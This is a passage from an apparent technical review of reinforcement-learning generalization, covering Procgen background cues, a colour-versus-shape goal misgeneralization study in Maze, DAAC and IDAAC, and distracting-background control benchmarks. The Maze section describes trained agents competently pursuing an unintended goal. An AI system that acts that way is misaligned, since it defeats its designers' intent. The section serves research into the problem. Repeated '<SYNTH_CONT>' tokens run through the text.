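| Climber | 8.63 | 6.96 | 19% | 85% |
| Jumper | 8.55 | 6.85 | 20% | 63% |
| Ninja | 7.49 | 6.29 | 16% | 63% |

The losses are much smaller, even though these agents had more chances to learn false associations between scenery and reward. Training on many backgrounds seems to have made a new one less disruptive. The remaining loss of 1.2 to 1.7 points could come from unfamiliar pictures, the removal of a cue the agent had learned to use, or both.

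Swapping the backgrounds of two training levels would separate these causes better, since the agent would have seen both backgrounds before. If it had learned that the desert goes with short levels, putting the desert behind a long level should mislead it. Raileanu and Fergus ran a similar test, but on single images instead of whole attempts at a level. They collected 1,000 images from 20 training levels of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, and redrew each image with ten other backgrounds. If those backgrounds came from the game's own set, the agent had probably seen many of them in training.

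One study compared the network's response to each original image with its response to ten copies with altered backgrounds. The features that feed into the choice of action changed more in standard PPO than in two methods the study introduced, which keep value estimation out of the policy network. Standard PPO's value estimates also changed with the background. In some cases, a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels was less affected than any agent trained on 200.

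Raileanu and Fergus's results for the policy were inconclusive. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and found no significant difference between the methods. The measure also has a flaw in Procgen, because several of the 15 button combinations can do the same thing. In Ninja, for example, two of them move the character right. If a network shifted its probability from one to the other when the background changed, the measure would count this as a different policy, even though the character moved as before. They didn't measure how many points the agents lost when the backgrounds were altered.

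C-Procgen, Tan and colleagues' modified version of the games, would help with the other half of such an experiment. It lets a researcher set the number of sections in a Ninja level, change the settings between attempts, and give each parallel copy of the game its own settings. When a setting varies at random, the program can also report the value chosen for each attempt. A researcher could use this to keep the levels' difficulty constant, or to check whether long levels happen to share a background. But its developers don't describe a setting for the background, and they report no experiments on scenery.

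There is therefore little direct evidence that Procgen agents use backgrounds as reward cues. No researchers in these experiments trained an agent with a background deliberately tied to reward, then broke the link to measure how many points the agent lost. The evidence that new scenery disrupts play is much stronger.

### Colour and shape in a maze

The best-documented case of an agent relying on colour in a Procgen game involves the colour of the goal, not the scenery. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) ran the original experiment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated it and then analysed it closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent competently pursues a goal its designer didn't intend.

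Di Langosco and colleagues changed Procgen's Maze game by replacing the usual goal, a piece of cheese, with a yellow line. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the line. The size and layout of the maze, the position of the line and the background texture all varied during training. In the test, the researchers replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between an object of the right shape and one of the right colour. It reliably went to the yellow gem, and several training runs gave the same result.

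Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with this comparison. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, 25 squares on each side, the line disappeared completely in about half the levels they sampled, while the gem disappeared in only about a fifth. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

They therefore built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million attempts. In each experiment, the agents differed only in their training seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels.

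The researchers measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other. When one of the objects was invisible, agents still ran into it first about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference. To check that an agent could still navigate, they also measured how many steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent needed four on average, and one that moved at random needed 96.

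In the first experiment, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study. Several had no preference but still played well. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Two agents trained the same way could therefore make opposite choices because their random seeds differed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red and green and no blue. Against a black background, the objects appear in the channels as follows.

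| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward is the same either way. An agent that learns to use the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem instead and appears to choose by colour. If the line is green, it looks exactly like the training goal in that channel, so the agent goes to the line and appears to choose by shape. An agent that uses the red channel does the reverse.

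In the first experiment, agents chose the green line more often than the red one, although the explanation gives no reason to expect a difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the textures in Maze are biased towards certain colours, which can make an object stand out more in one colour channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, the results for the two lines became much more alike. On a grey background the difference disappeared, although more of the agents had trouble finding their way. The background seems to have influenced which colour the agents learned to look for, even though it did not predict reward.

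They also gave the agents trained on black a choice between a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, and the rest split about evenly between the two. If the channels alone explained the agents' choices, an agent that preferred green to red should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated, but one accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both colour and shape.

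Another result fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible in only one colour channel, and they expected this to prevent goal misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents went for the line and about half for the gem. They say they can't explain this.

To look for rarer differences between agents, researchers trained 512 of them to reach a white line, visible in all three colour channels, on a black background. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still played well. Another was highly capable in every test and never showed a colour preference. A third did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A study that trained only a few agents would probably have missed all three.

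## Why does estimating value draw the background into the network?

A PPO network usually has a single encoder, which turns an image into a vector of features, with two small outputs on top, one for the policy and one for the value function. Training the value function therefore also changes the encoder. If scenery helps to predict value, the encoder learns to represent scenery, and the policy has to select actions using features that include it. Raileanu and Fergus trace the problem to what they call the policy-value representation asymmetry, meaning that estimating value accurately requires more information about a level than choosing a good action does.

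### Two levels that open alike

In their example, two Ninja levels have opening screens that differ only in scenery. The agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, so the screens are worth about 9.76 and 9.51 points. The goal is off the screen in both, so the best prediction for a value function that ignored scenery would be about 9.64 for each, with an error of about 0.125. The agent in the example, trained on 200 levels, predicted a higher value for the black level. Its policy doesn't need to tell the two screens apart, because the best first move is to the right in both.

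An error of 0.125 is small, and differences in difficulty probably matter more than differences in length. PPO agents average 7.3 points on their 200 Ninja training levels, so they fail in about a quarter of attempts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always succeeds in 73% of the levels and always fails in the rest. A value function that couldn't distinguish the two groups would have an average squared error of about 18, compared with 0.016 for the black and blue pair. Recognising the hard levels by their scenery would remove almost all of that error.

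The argument is strongest for games that show only part of the level at a time. In Heist or Chaser, the whole level is visible, so the value function can estimate the remaining reward from the layout.

Scenery in the encoder does harm only if the policy responds to it. The policy could in principle give those features no weight, but Song and colleagues' linear example showed that gradient descent tends to spread weight over all the inputs that are informative in training, including the irrelevant ones.

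### Signs that the value function memorises levels

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new ones, but their value functions had larger errors at the end of training. This fits the theory, but the number of levels could explain both trends by itself, since a larger set is harder to memorise and gives more varied practice.

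They also plotted the predicted value during an attempt in example levels from CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper. The true value rises almost in a straight line as the agent nears the goal, from 9.76 to 10 in the black Ninja level. The predictions of agents trained on 200 levels rose in nearly the same way, although the screen doesn't show how far away the goal is. The predictions of agents trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow a straight line. The estimates of the CoinRun network trained on 100 levels also rose steadily, and attribution linked them to background objects.

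Agents trained on more levels also predicted values for the opening screen that varied less from level to level. Raileanu and Fergus show this for Climber, Jumper and Ninja, which they chose because the effect is clearest there.

These results show that the value function recognises levels, but they don't show whether it does so by scenery or layout. The background-swapping test isolates scenery. In that test, PPO's predicted values changed more than the advantages predicted by Raileanu and Fergus's methods. However, advantages are usually smaller than values, so part of the difference may be due to scale.

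### Predicting advantage instead of value

Raileanu and Fergus argue that giving the policy and the value function separate networks isn't enough to solve the problem. They cite earlier experiments in which agents with separate networks learned much more slowly and made no progress in many games. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, so its encoder seems to need a second task to help it learn useful features.

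Those experiments come from the work that introduced Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG). PPG uses two networks but stops at intervals to train the policy network to predict value as well, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. Raileanu and Fergus's first method, DAAC (Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic), trains the policy network to predict advantages instead. The policy network, with weights θ, maximizes

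J_DAAC(θ) = J_π(θ) + α_s S(θ) − α_a L_A(θ)

L_A(θ) = average of ( A_θ(s, a) − Â )²

J_π is PPO's clipped objective. S is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions, so this term encourages exploration. L_A is the error in the predicted advantages. The value network has its own weights, φ, and minimizes

L_V(φ) = average of ( V_φ(s) − V̂ )²

where V̂ is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. The value network also supplies the advantage targets:

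Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV_φ(s_{t+1}) − V_φ(s_t)

Each δ measures how much better a step turned out than the value network predicted, and λ, set to 0.95, reduces the weight of later steps. The advantage error had a weight α_a of 0.25 in the best settings. After each round of play, the policy network trains on the new data for one pass and the value network for nine.

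The Ninja pair shows why advantages might depend less on scenery. Suppose standing still for one step only delays the goal by one step. Its advantage is then 10 × 0.999²⁵ − 10 × 0.999²⁴, or about −0.0098, in the black level and about −0.0095 in the blue level. The values of the two levels differ by 0.25, but these advantages differ by only 0.00025, so a network estimating advantages would gain almost nothing by using the background to distinguish the levels. Raileanu and Fergus found that a PPO agent's estimated advantages for standing still were also very similar in the two levels.

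Other advantages can depend heavily on the level. A running jump has a positive advantage if the landing is safe and a negative one if there is a bomb off screen, and a network that recognises the level can predict which applies. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for predicting advantages. They suggest that it may make the network less likely to memorise how many steps remain, or that advantages may reflect the state of the game more than its appearance.

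### Hiding the order of the images

The second method, IDAAC (Invariant DAAC), adds an adversary to discourage the policy's encoder from recording how far the agent has progressed. A small network called the discriminator receives the features of two images from the same attempt, f_i and f_j, and estimates the probability D(f_i, f_j) that the first image came earlier. If image i did come earlier, a suitable loss for training the discriminator is

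L_D = −log D(f_i, f_j) − log[ 1 − D(f_j, f_i) ]

The formula printed in the paper has the features in the same order in both terms. That would make ½ the best answer for every pair and teach the discriminator nothing, so it is probably a misprint. The encoder has the opposite aim, which is to leave the discriminator unsure:

L_E = −½ log D(f_i, f_j) − ½ log[ 1 − D(f_i, f_j) ]

This loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when D is ½. It rises to 1.20 when the discriminator is 90% sure. The policy network then maximizes

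J_IDAAC = J_DAAC − α_i L_E

with α_i set to 0.001.

The adversary discourages the encoder from representing scenery that changes during an attempt, such as a scrolling background, but it has little direct effect on a theme that stays the same throughout a level. If every image in an attempt has desert walls, the walls can't be used to tell which image came first, so the encoder can keep representing them. Hiding progress can also remove information that a task requires. Raileanu and Fergus expect the most benefit in games where the agent sees only part of a level, has a goal to reach, and plays levels of different lengths.

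### Scores and ablations

The table gives average scores over all 16 Procgen games, after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The scores are PPO-normalized, meaning PPO's score on the same games is 100. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
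| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

The best image-augmentation method in the comparison scored 139.7 on the full range. DAAC and IDAAC also did better than PPO and PPG on control tasks with video backgrounds.

IDAAC's lead over DAAC is only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs, so the adversary has no clear effect on the average. DAAC's lead over PPG is larger, and the pattern fits the theory. PPG, which trains its policy network to predict value, does better than DAAC on the training levels but worse on the full range. In Climber, for example, PPG scored 10.2 in training and DAAC 10.0, but on the full range PPG scored 2.8 and DAAC 7.8.

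But two games account for DAAC's average lead over PPG. DAAC scored 17.8 in BigFish, compared with 11.2 for PPG and 3.7 for PPO, and 20.7 in Plunder, compared with 14.3 and 5.2. Without those two games, DAAC and PPG both average about 130% of PPO's score in the published results. PPO also did badly on its training levels in Plunder, scoring 6.1 to DAAC's 22.5, so DAAC's gain over PPO there comes mostly from learning the game better rather than from a smaller generalization gap.

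To see which parts of DAAC matter, Raileanu and Fergus tested two altered versions, running each five times. DVAC keeps the separate policy and value networks, but its policy network predicts value instead of advantage. AAC has one network that predicts both. DAAC did better than both versions in most games, though the difference was small in CaveFlyer and Maze. DVAC's lower scores suggest that DAAC's gains don't come only from a more accurate value network. AAC's lower scores suggest that predicting advantages doesn't help enough if value errors still train the policy's encoder.

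Both altered versions train the policy's features on value, and neither has a policy network without a second task. They therefore can't show whether predicting advantages helps or only does less harm than predicting value.

### What the actor and the critic encode

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) ran that missing comparison in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with separate networks and no second task, using one pass through the data for the actor (the policy network) and nine for the critic (the value network), as in DAAC. Agents with separate networks scored higher than ordinary PPO agents on both training and test levels. They also outscored PPO agents whose single network had four times as many parameters. Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference.

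This supports separating the networks but casts doubt on the need for an advantage target. It also conflicts with the earlier experiments that Raileanu and Fergus cited against plain separation, and it isn't clear why the results differ. DAAC is still used with its advantage output. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026), for instance, adopts it for the reasons Raileanu and Fergus gave.

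Garcin and colleagues also measured how much information the features contain about which level is being played. At the end of training, they recorded play on the training levels, sampled 4,096 steps, and estimated the mutual information between the features and the level's identity. The table gives this as a percentage of the information about level identity available in the images.

| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Separate actor |
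|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% |

DCPG, from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a variant of PPG that delays training the value function. In PPO, the actor's features retained less information about the level once the actor had its own network, while the separate critic's features retained 88.4%. This matches the theory's prediction that an encoder keeps less of what distinguishes one level from another when it doesn't have to estimate value.

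Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an invented assembly line. An agent accepts or rejects each part, and accepting a defective one ends the attempt. Levels differ in the kinds and number of parts. An ideal actor only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. An ideal critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left in the level. Its features could leave out whether the current part is defective, so they wouldn't be enough to choose the right action.

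They also adapt Bertran and colleagues' limit on the generalization gap by replacing the information the policy reveals about its training levels with the information the actor's features contain about the current level. The two aren't obviously interchangeable, so the new limit is better treated as a reason to care about level information than as a way to calculate the gap.

PPG and DCPG complicate the theory. Their actors retain more information about the level than PPO's does, yet they score higher on new levels. Garcin and colleagues explain this by dividing what the features Z reveal about value V into two parts, where I stands for mutual information and L for the level's identity:

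I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

The first part is information about value that is useful within any level, such as whether an enemy is close. The part in brackets is specific to particular levels. A small batch covers few situations, so a network can fit it using level-specific details. PPG trains its policy network on value using data from 32 rounds together, about 524,000 steps instead of 16,000. When Garcin and colleagues varied the size of this batch, performance improved only with large, diverse batches. Training the policy network on value may therefore be harmful with little data and helpful with a lot.

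Other results also show that level information isn't a reliable guide to performance. Image augmentation improved PPO's scores but left the actor's level information almost unchanged, at 54.3%. The results for MICo, an objective that arranges features according to differences in value, fit the original theory better. Applying it to the PPO actor raised level information to 84.7% and generally lowered scores.

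The measurements cover everything that identifies a level, including its layout, so they don't show how much of the difference between actor and critic is due to scenery. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) supports the more general claim that the training objective shapes the features. It found that PPO's features grouped situations that call for the same action, while those of two value-learning algorithms grouped situations with equivalent rewards and consequences. One of the two, Deep SARSA, collects data the same way PPO does, so data collection can't explain the difference.

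### How much of the network has to be separate

If value estimation mainly affects the later layers, the policy and the value function could share the early ones. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) tested this with a network that had 15 convolutional layers, which process the image. It compared four designs on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs of each. The fully separate design also predicted advantages, as DAAC does.

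| Design | Layers shared | Total layers | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Late separation had the best median score and the best interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Late separation roughly matched or beat full separation in every game except Plunder. Value errors can therefore train two-thirds of the policy's convolutional layers without obviously hurting performance. Nafi and colleagues suggest that these layers detect edges and parts of objects, which are needed both to choose actions and to estimate value.

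Early separation did worse than late separation, although it gave the policy more layers of its own. The researchers suspect that a long separate branch gets too little training signal from the value function. They tried adding an advantage output to that branch and, in another version, training the policy and value function in separate phases. Each change helped in some games, but neither solved the problem overall.

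In Plunder, only full separation worked. An attempt ends when a countdown bar at the top of the screen runs out, so the bar strongly predicts the remaining reward. Maps of the regions that most affected each network showed that the late-separation policy responded to the whole bar, while the fully separate policy responded to the end of the bar and to enemy ships. The bar still predicts reward in new levels, unlike a background that has coincided with reward by chance. Plunder therefore shows how a strong predictor of value can distract a policy, but not how a spurious correlation forms.

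### A critic that can't tell levels apart

Raileanu and Fergus worry that the value function will learn to recognise levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can also suffer when the value function does not recognise them, because it then predicts an average value that is wrong for each level.

In the paper's example, an easy and a hard level look the same to the critic. In the easy level, the better action earns 1 point and the worse one 0.9. In the hard level, they earn 0.2 and 0. As the agent learns to choose the better action, the critic's prediction approaches the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. The worse action in the easy level then seems to have an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so training makes it more likely. The better action in the hard level seems to have an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training makes it less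 likely. These errors balance out on average, and the agent in this simple model eventually learns the right action, but they disrupt learning until then.

Their solution is to give the level number to the critic but not the actor. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on 600 new ones. In one version, the level number adjusted the critic's features, and the average normalized score rose by 21.2%. In another, the critic had a separate output for each level, and the score rose by 40.8%. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 28 and 47 percentage points. The ordinary PPO agents were weak, scoring 5.76 in CoinRun and 1.40 in Climber, compared with 8.6 and 5.6 for Raileanu and Fergus's, so a stronger baseline might have left less room for improvement.

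The two accounts can both be true. A critic gives the actor misleading advantages if it can't recognise the level, but if it relies on scenery to do so, it can bring that scenery into a shared encoder. Giving the critic the level number could in principle help with both problems, because it would no longer need the background to tell levels apart. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the level number makes the features less sensitive to scenery.

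## What do distracting backgrounds do to agents in continuous control?

Continuous control tests use simulated robots instead of games. Researchers add the backgrounds themselves, so they can vary them without changing the task. Standard agents lose more than half their score in many of the tests. The results show that agents have trouble ignoring irrelevant backgrounds and that unfamiliar backgrounds disrupt them. There is much less evidence that agents treat backgrounds as a sign of reward.

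### How researchers build the tests

Most of the tests use the DeepMind Control Suite, which contains simulated tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, catching a ball in a cup and making a two-legged robot walk. The agent controls continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, instead of pressing buttons. An episode lasts 1,000 simulation steps, each worth up to 1 point, so the maximum score is 1,000. The standard version has one unchanging backdrop. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) that everything that changes in the picture is then related to the task, so this version can't measure how well an agent ignores irrelevant changes.

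Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) had already used real video as a background in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, mainly in Atari games. They replaced every pure black pixel in the game with the corresponding pixel from a video of cars driving, and played the frames in order so that the motion looked natural. They used the same 840 videos for training and testing, so the test didn't measure performance on new ones.

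Zhang and colleagues also replaced the floor with video in four simulated robot tasks, but left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark because they found that the trained policies ignored the image completely. A background can't distract such a policy, so a good score in front of a video doesn't prove that the agent has learned to pick out the robot.

The Distracting Control Suite adds three kinds of visual change to six DeepMind Control tasks, each with an adjustable intensity.

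| Change | What varies | What the intensity controls |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Real video replaces the sky | The number of videos, up to 60, or how strongly the video shows through |
| Colour | The colours of all objects | The largest change allowed in the red, green and blue channels |
| Camera | The angle, distance and tilt of the view | How far and how fast the camera can move |

An experimenter can combine the three distractions, and can keep each one fixed during an episode or let it change smoothly. The program picks a random background video and starting frame for each episode. It plays the video to one end, then reverses direction, so there are no sudden cuts. The physics and rewards stay the same.

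The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020), tests only how agents trained in one fixed scene cope when its appearance changes. Two of its four tests, one easy and one hard, randomise the colours of the background, floor and robot. The other two, also one easy and one hard, replace the background with natural video. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) introduced another benchmark that increases the visual variety of the DMControl suite.

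### How much agents lose

Stone and colleagues first trained agents without distractions, then tested them with distractions added. They used two learning algorithms, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and QT-Opt. SAC stores past experience and reuses it. QT-Opt learns how valuable each action is and searches for the best one, without a separate policy network. Both needed randomly cropped training images to learn the tasks well. SAC averaged 265 points without cropping and 836 with a variant called RAD, which crops each image once.

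Changes of colour did the least damage. The best agents lost half their score only when each colour channel could shift by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the camera, the corresponding intensity was 0.2, which allows angles of up to 18 degrees and distances from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. Backgrounds did the most damage. To vary their strength, the researchers blended the video with the original sky:

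background = β × video + (1 − β) × original sky

The best agents lost half their score at a β below 0.1, when the video was faint. Moving and frozen video had similar effects.

As the number of background videos used in training increased, agents scored lower on those videos but higher on 30 unseen ones, until the improvement on unseen videos levelled off. Agents trained on moving backgrounds scored higher than those trained on still ones, so motion is not necessarily what makes a background harmful. Stone and colleagues suggest that a moving background gives the agent more variety because it sees a new picture at every step instead of once per episode.

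Combining the three distractions reduced scores by more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. In the 2021 results, the agents failed to learn effective policies at the suite's medium difficulty.

More recent agents do much better. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares average scores over the six tasks after 500,000 training steps, using videos held back for the test. The table's scores without distractions come from Stone and colleagues.

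| Agent | Without distractions | With distractions |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 270 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 343 |
| QT-Opt with two crops averaged (DrQ) | 801 | 265 |
| CURL | – | 391 |
| DreamerV3 | – | 277 |
| HRSSM | – | 599 |
| VIBES | – | 701 |

Three of the older agents have scores both with and without distractions, and their scores were 58% to 68% lower with distractions. VIBES, the method Freed and colleagues introduce, recovered most of that loss, but its average score was still below what the older agents reached without distractions. Freed and colleagues ran DreamerV3, HRSSM and VIBES themselves and copied the other scores from earlier papers, so small differences between the two sets of scores may not mean much.

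Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, SAC with RAD dropped from 962 to 173, while VIBES scored 930. In Walker, VIBES scored 574, less than CURL's 678.

### Three reasons for a low score

An agent may score badly because it devoted features to the background during training, because the test background is unfamiliar, or because it learned a link between background and reward that no longer holds.

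These causes can occur together, but an experimenter can partly separate them by choosing what the agent sees in training and in the test.

| Scenery in training | Scenery in the test | What a low score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed backdrop | New colours or videos | Disruption by unfamiliar scenery |
| Videos unrelated to the task | The same videos, with a plain-backdrop agent for comparison | The cost of learning amid irrelevant detail |
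| A short list of videos | Videos held back from training | Unfamiliar scenery, a false reward cue, or both |
| Scenery tied to reward | The same scenery with the tie broken | Reliance on a false reward cue |

In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark and Stone and colleagues' first experiment, agents trained in front of one fixed backdrop. Like the single background in Ko and Ok's experiment, that backdrop couldn't serve as a reward cue, so the collapse in performance at a faint β must come from unfamiliarity. Later methods reduce this sensitivity to unfamiliar backgrounds mostly by altering the training images. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents need strong alterations to do well on the benchmark.

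When agents train and test on the same background videos, unfamiliar scenery can't explain a low score. Stone and colleagues found that scores on the training videos still fell as the number of videos rose. This is the best evidence in their study that irrelevant detail makes learning harder. A false reward cue is an unlikely explanation, because more videos make each one harder to memorise, and any association the agent did learn would still hold in the test.

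### Features spent on scenery

Agents that learn a world model, which predicts future features and rewards, are especially likely to encode the background. DreamerV3 trains its policy on experience simulated by such a model, and trains the model to reconstruct each image from its features. A background video covers more pixels than a thin robot arm, so encoding the video can reduce the reconstruction error more than encoding the arm.

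In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) studied this using a small test environment with no reward. Each image shows a geometric shape in front of a frame from a random video. The agent's actions change the shape, its size and its colour, but its position is random at every step, so remembering the position doesn't help predict what comes next. DreamerV3's features still recorded the position almost exactly. When the model then predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing new images, it largely lost track of the shape, even though the shape was predictable. Because the environment had no reward, a link between position and reward can't explain why the features recorded the position.

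How a model learns partly determines which scenery enters its features. Zhang and colleagues tested their world model, StarWM, with background video played in its normal order and with the frames shuffled at random. One of StarWM's training signals favours content that stays similar within an episode but differs between episodes. The target in Reacher fits that description because it stays in one place until the episode ends, and so does a video played in order.

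StarWM averaged 690 in Reacher when the background video's frames were shuffled and 391 when they played in order, apparently because the ordered video displaced the target from the model's features. When the researchers also trained the model's attention to predict reward, it scored 657 with shuffled frames and 789 with ordered video. Each result is an average of only three training runs, but a direct measurement in the small test environment supports the explanation for the low score. There, the features accounted for 80% of the variation in a stationary object's position with shuffled frames and 13% with ordered video.

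Encoding the background doesn't always lower an agent's score. Freed and colleagues trained agents to lift a cube and turn a tap with a robot arm, placing the arm in one of 88 real indoor scenes at the start of each episode. After training, they compared each image with images from other episodes and found the five with the most similar features. If the features held no information about the scene, about 1% of these neighbours would show the same scene. For DreamerV3, about 41% did in both tasks, compared with 8% and 6% for VIBES.

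But DreamerV3 scored 607 in the cube task and 851 in the tap task, while VIBES scored 562 and 757, and neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3's network had about three times as many learned parameters, so it may have had enough capacity to represent both the scene and the task. A version with fewer than 700,000 parameters scored only 105 in the tap task. This fits the idea that scenery uses up a network's capacity, although a network that small might also score poorly in front of a plain backdrop.

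### When a short list of videos predicts reward

A background video chosen at random, independently of the task, does not predict reward in the long run. Over a limited number of episodes, however, some videos will coincide with higher scores by chance, as some backgrounds do in a small set of Procgen levels. If an episode's score has standard deviation σ, the average score over the n episodes that show a given video has standard deviation σ/√n. Training for 500,000 steps gives about 500 episodes. With four videos, each appears in about 125 episodes, and the standard deviation of its average score is 0.09σ. With 60 videos, each appears in about eight episodes, and the standard deviation rises to 0.35σ.

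These associations are less stable than those in Procgen, where every attempt at a training level pairs the same background with the same layout. In the control tasks, the starting position changes when a video reappears, so any association between that video and good starts weakens over more episodes.

Raileanu and Fergus say that their control experiments contain spurious correlations between backgrounds and rewards, because the program picks each episode's video from a list. They used three tasks, Cartpole Balance, Cartpole Swingup and Ball in Cup, each in one version with natural video backgrounds and another with synthetic ones. They trained agents on 80% of the backgrounds and tested them on the other 20%, repeating each experiment ten times.

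DAAC and IDAAC beat PPO, PPG and the image-augmentation method UCB-DrAC in all three tasks, with both kinds of background. IDAAC's adversarial loss, which discourages the policy network from encoding how far the episode has progressed, had a weight of 0.1 here, a hundred times its weight in the Procgen experiments.

PPO learns from one round of data at a time, so a chance association between video and outcome is more plausible than one would expect from the long-run averages. In these experiments, each round of training used 2,048 steps from a single copy of the task. The agent repeated each action for eight simulation steps in Cartpole Swingup and four in the other two tasks. If the 2,048 steps count choices of action, a round contained about 16 episodes of Swingup or eight of the others. With a long list of videos, most videos in a round would appear only once, so a value function could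 use the video to recognise the episode and predict its outcome. In a later round, the same video would appear with a different outcome.

A video could also reveal how much time has passed. In Swingup, the agent gets little reward until the pole is upright, so the reward per step normally rises during an episode. If a video always started at its first frame, the network could learn which frames coincide with the later, higher-reward steps. The Distracting Control Suite weakens this connection by starting each video at a random frame.

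Raileanu and Fergus didn't test whether their agents had learned either kind of association. All their test videos were new, so PPO's lower scores could have come from unfamiliar scenery or from poorer learning amid distractions. Using a new video in every training episode would have removed the repeated pairings, but it would also have given the agent more visual variety, so either change could have explained an improvement. They could have run a clearer test by pairing certain videos with easy starting positions during training, then swapping the videos afterwards.

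### Distractors shaped like a reward curve

In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) designed distractors to resemble reward. Their agents receive numbers that describe the robot's state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, rather than images. The distractors are irrelevant numbers added to this input.

The reward-shaped distractors follow the typical course of reward in a walking or running task. Each one combines random noise, an oscillation at about the rhythm of a stride, and a rising curve:

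1 − e^(−κt)

Here t is the time since the episode began and κ sets how fast the curve rises. The curve reaches 63% of its final height at t = 1/κ and 95% at t = 3/κ. The robot's movements don't affect it, but it still correlates with what the agent does because the agent's behaviour also changes over the episode.

The easy version of the test adds six distractors, none of them reward-shaped. The medium version adds 50, of which six are reward-shaped and 28 imitate the statistics of real joint measurements. The hard version adds 100, with 14 reward-shaped and 60 imitations. The remaining distractors drift or oscillate independently. The table gives SAC's average scores over five runs of 300,000 steps each. The last column shows scores when a filter removed distractors before training.

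| Task | Real numbers in the list | No distractors | 6 added | 50 added | 100 added | 100 added, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 | 842 |
| Cheetah Run | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 | 436 |
| Reacher Hard | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 | 907 |

Agents coped with 50 distractors in Walker but failed almost completely in Reacher. Liu and colleagues found that the ratio of distractors to real state variables predicted failure better than the number of distractors did. With 50 distractors, that ratio is about 2 in Walker and 8 in Reacher.

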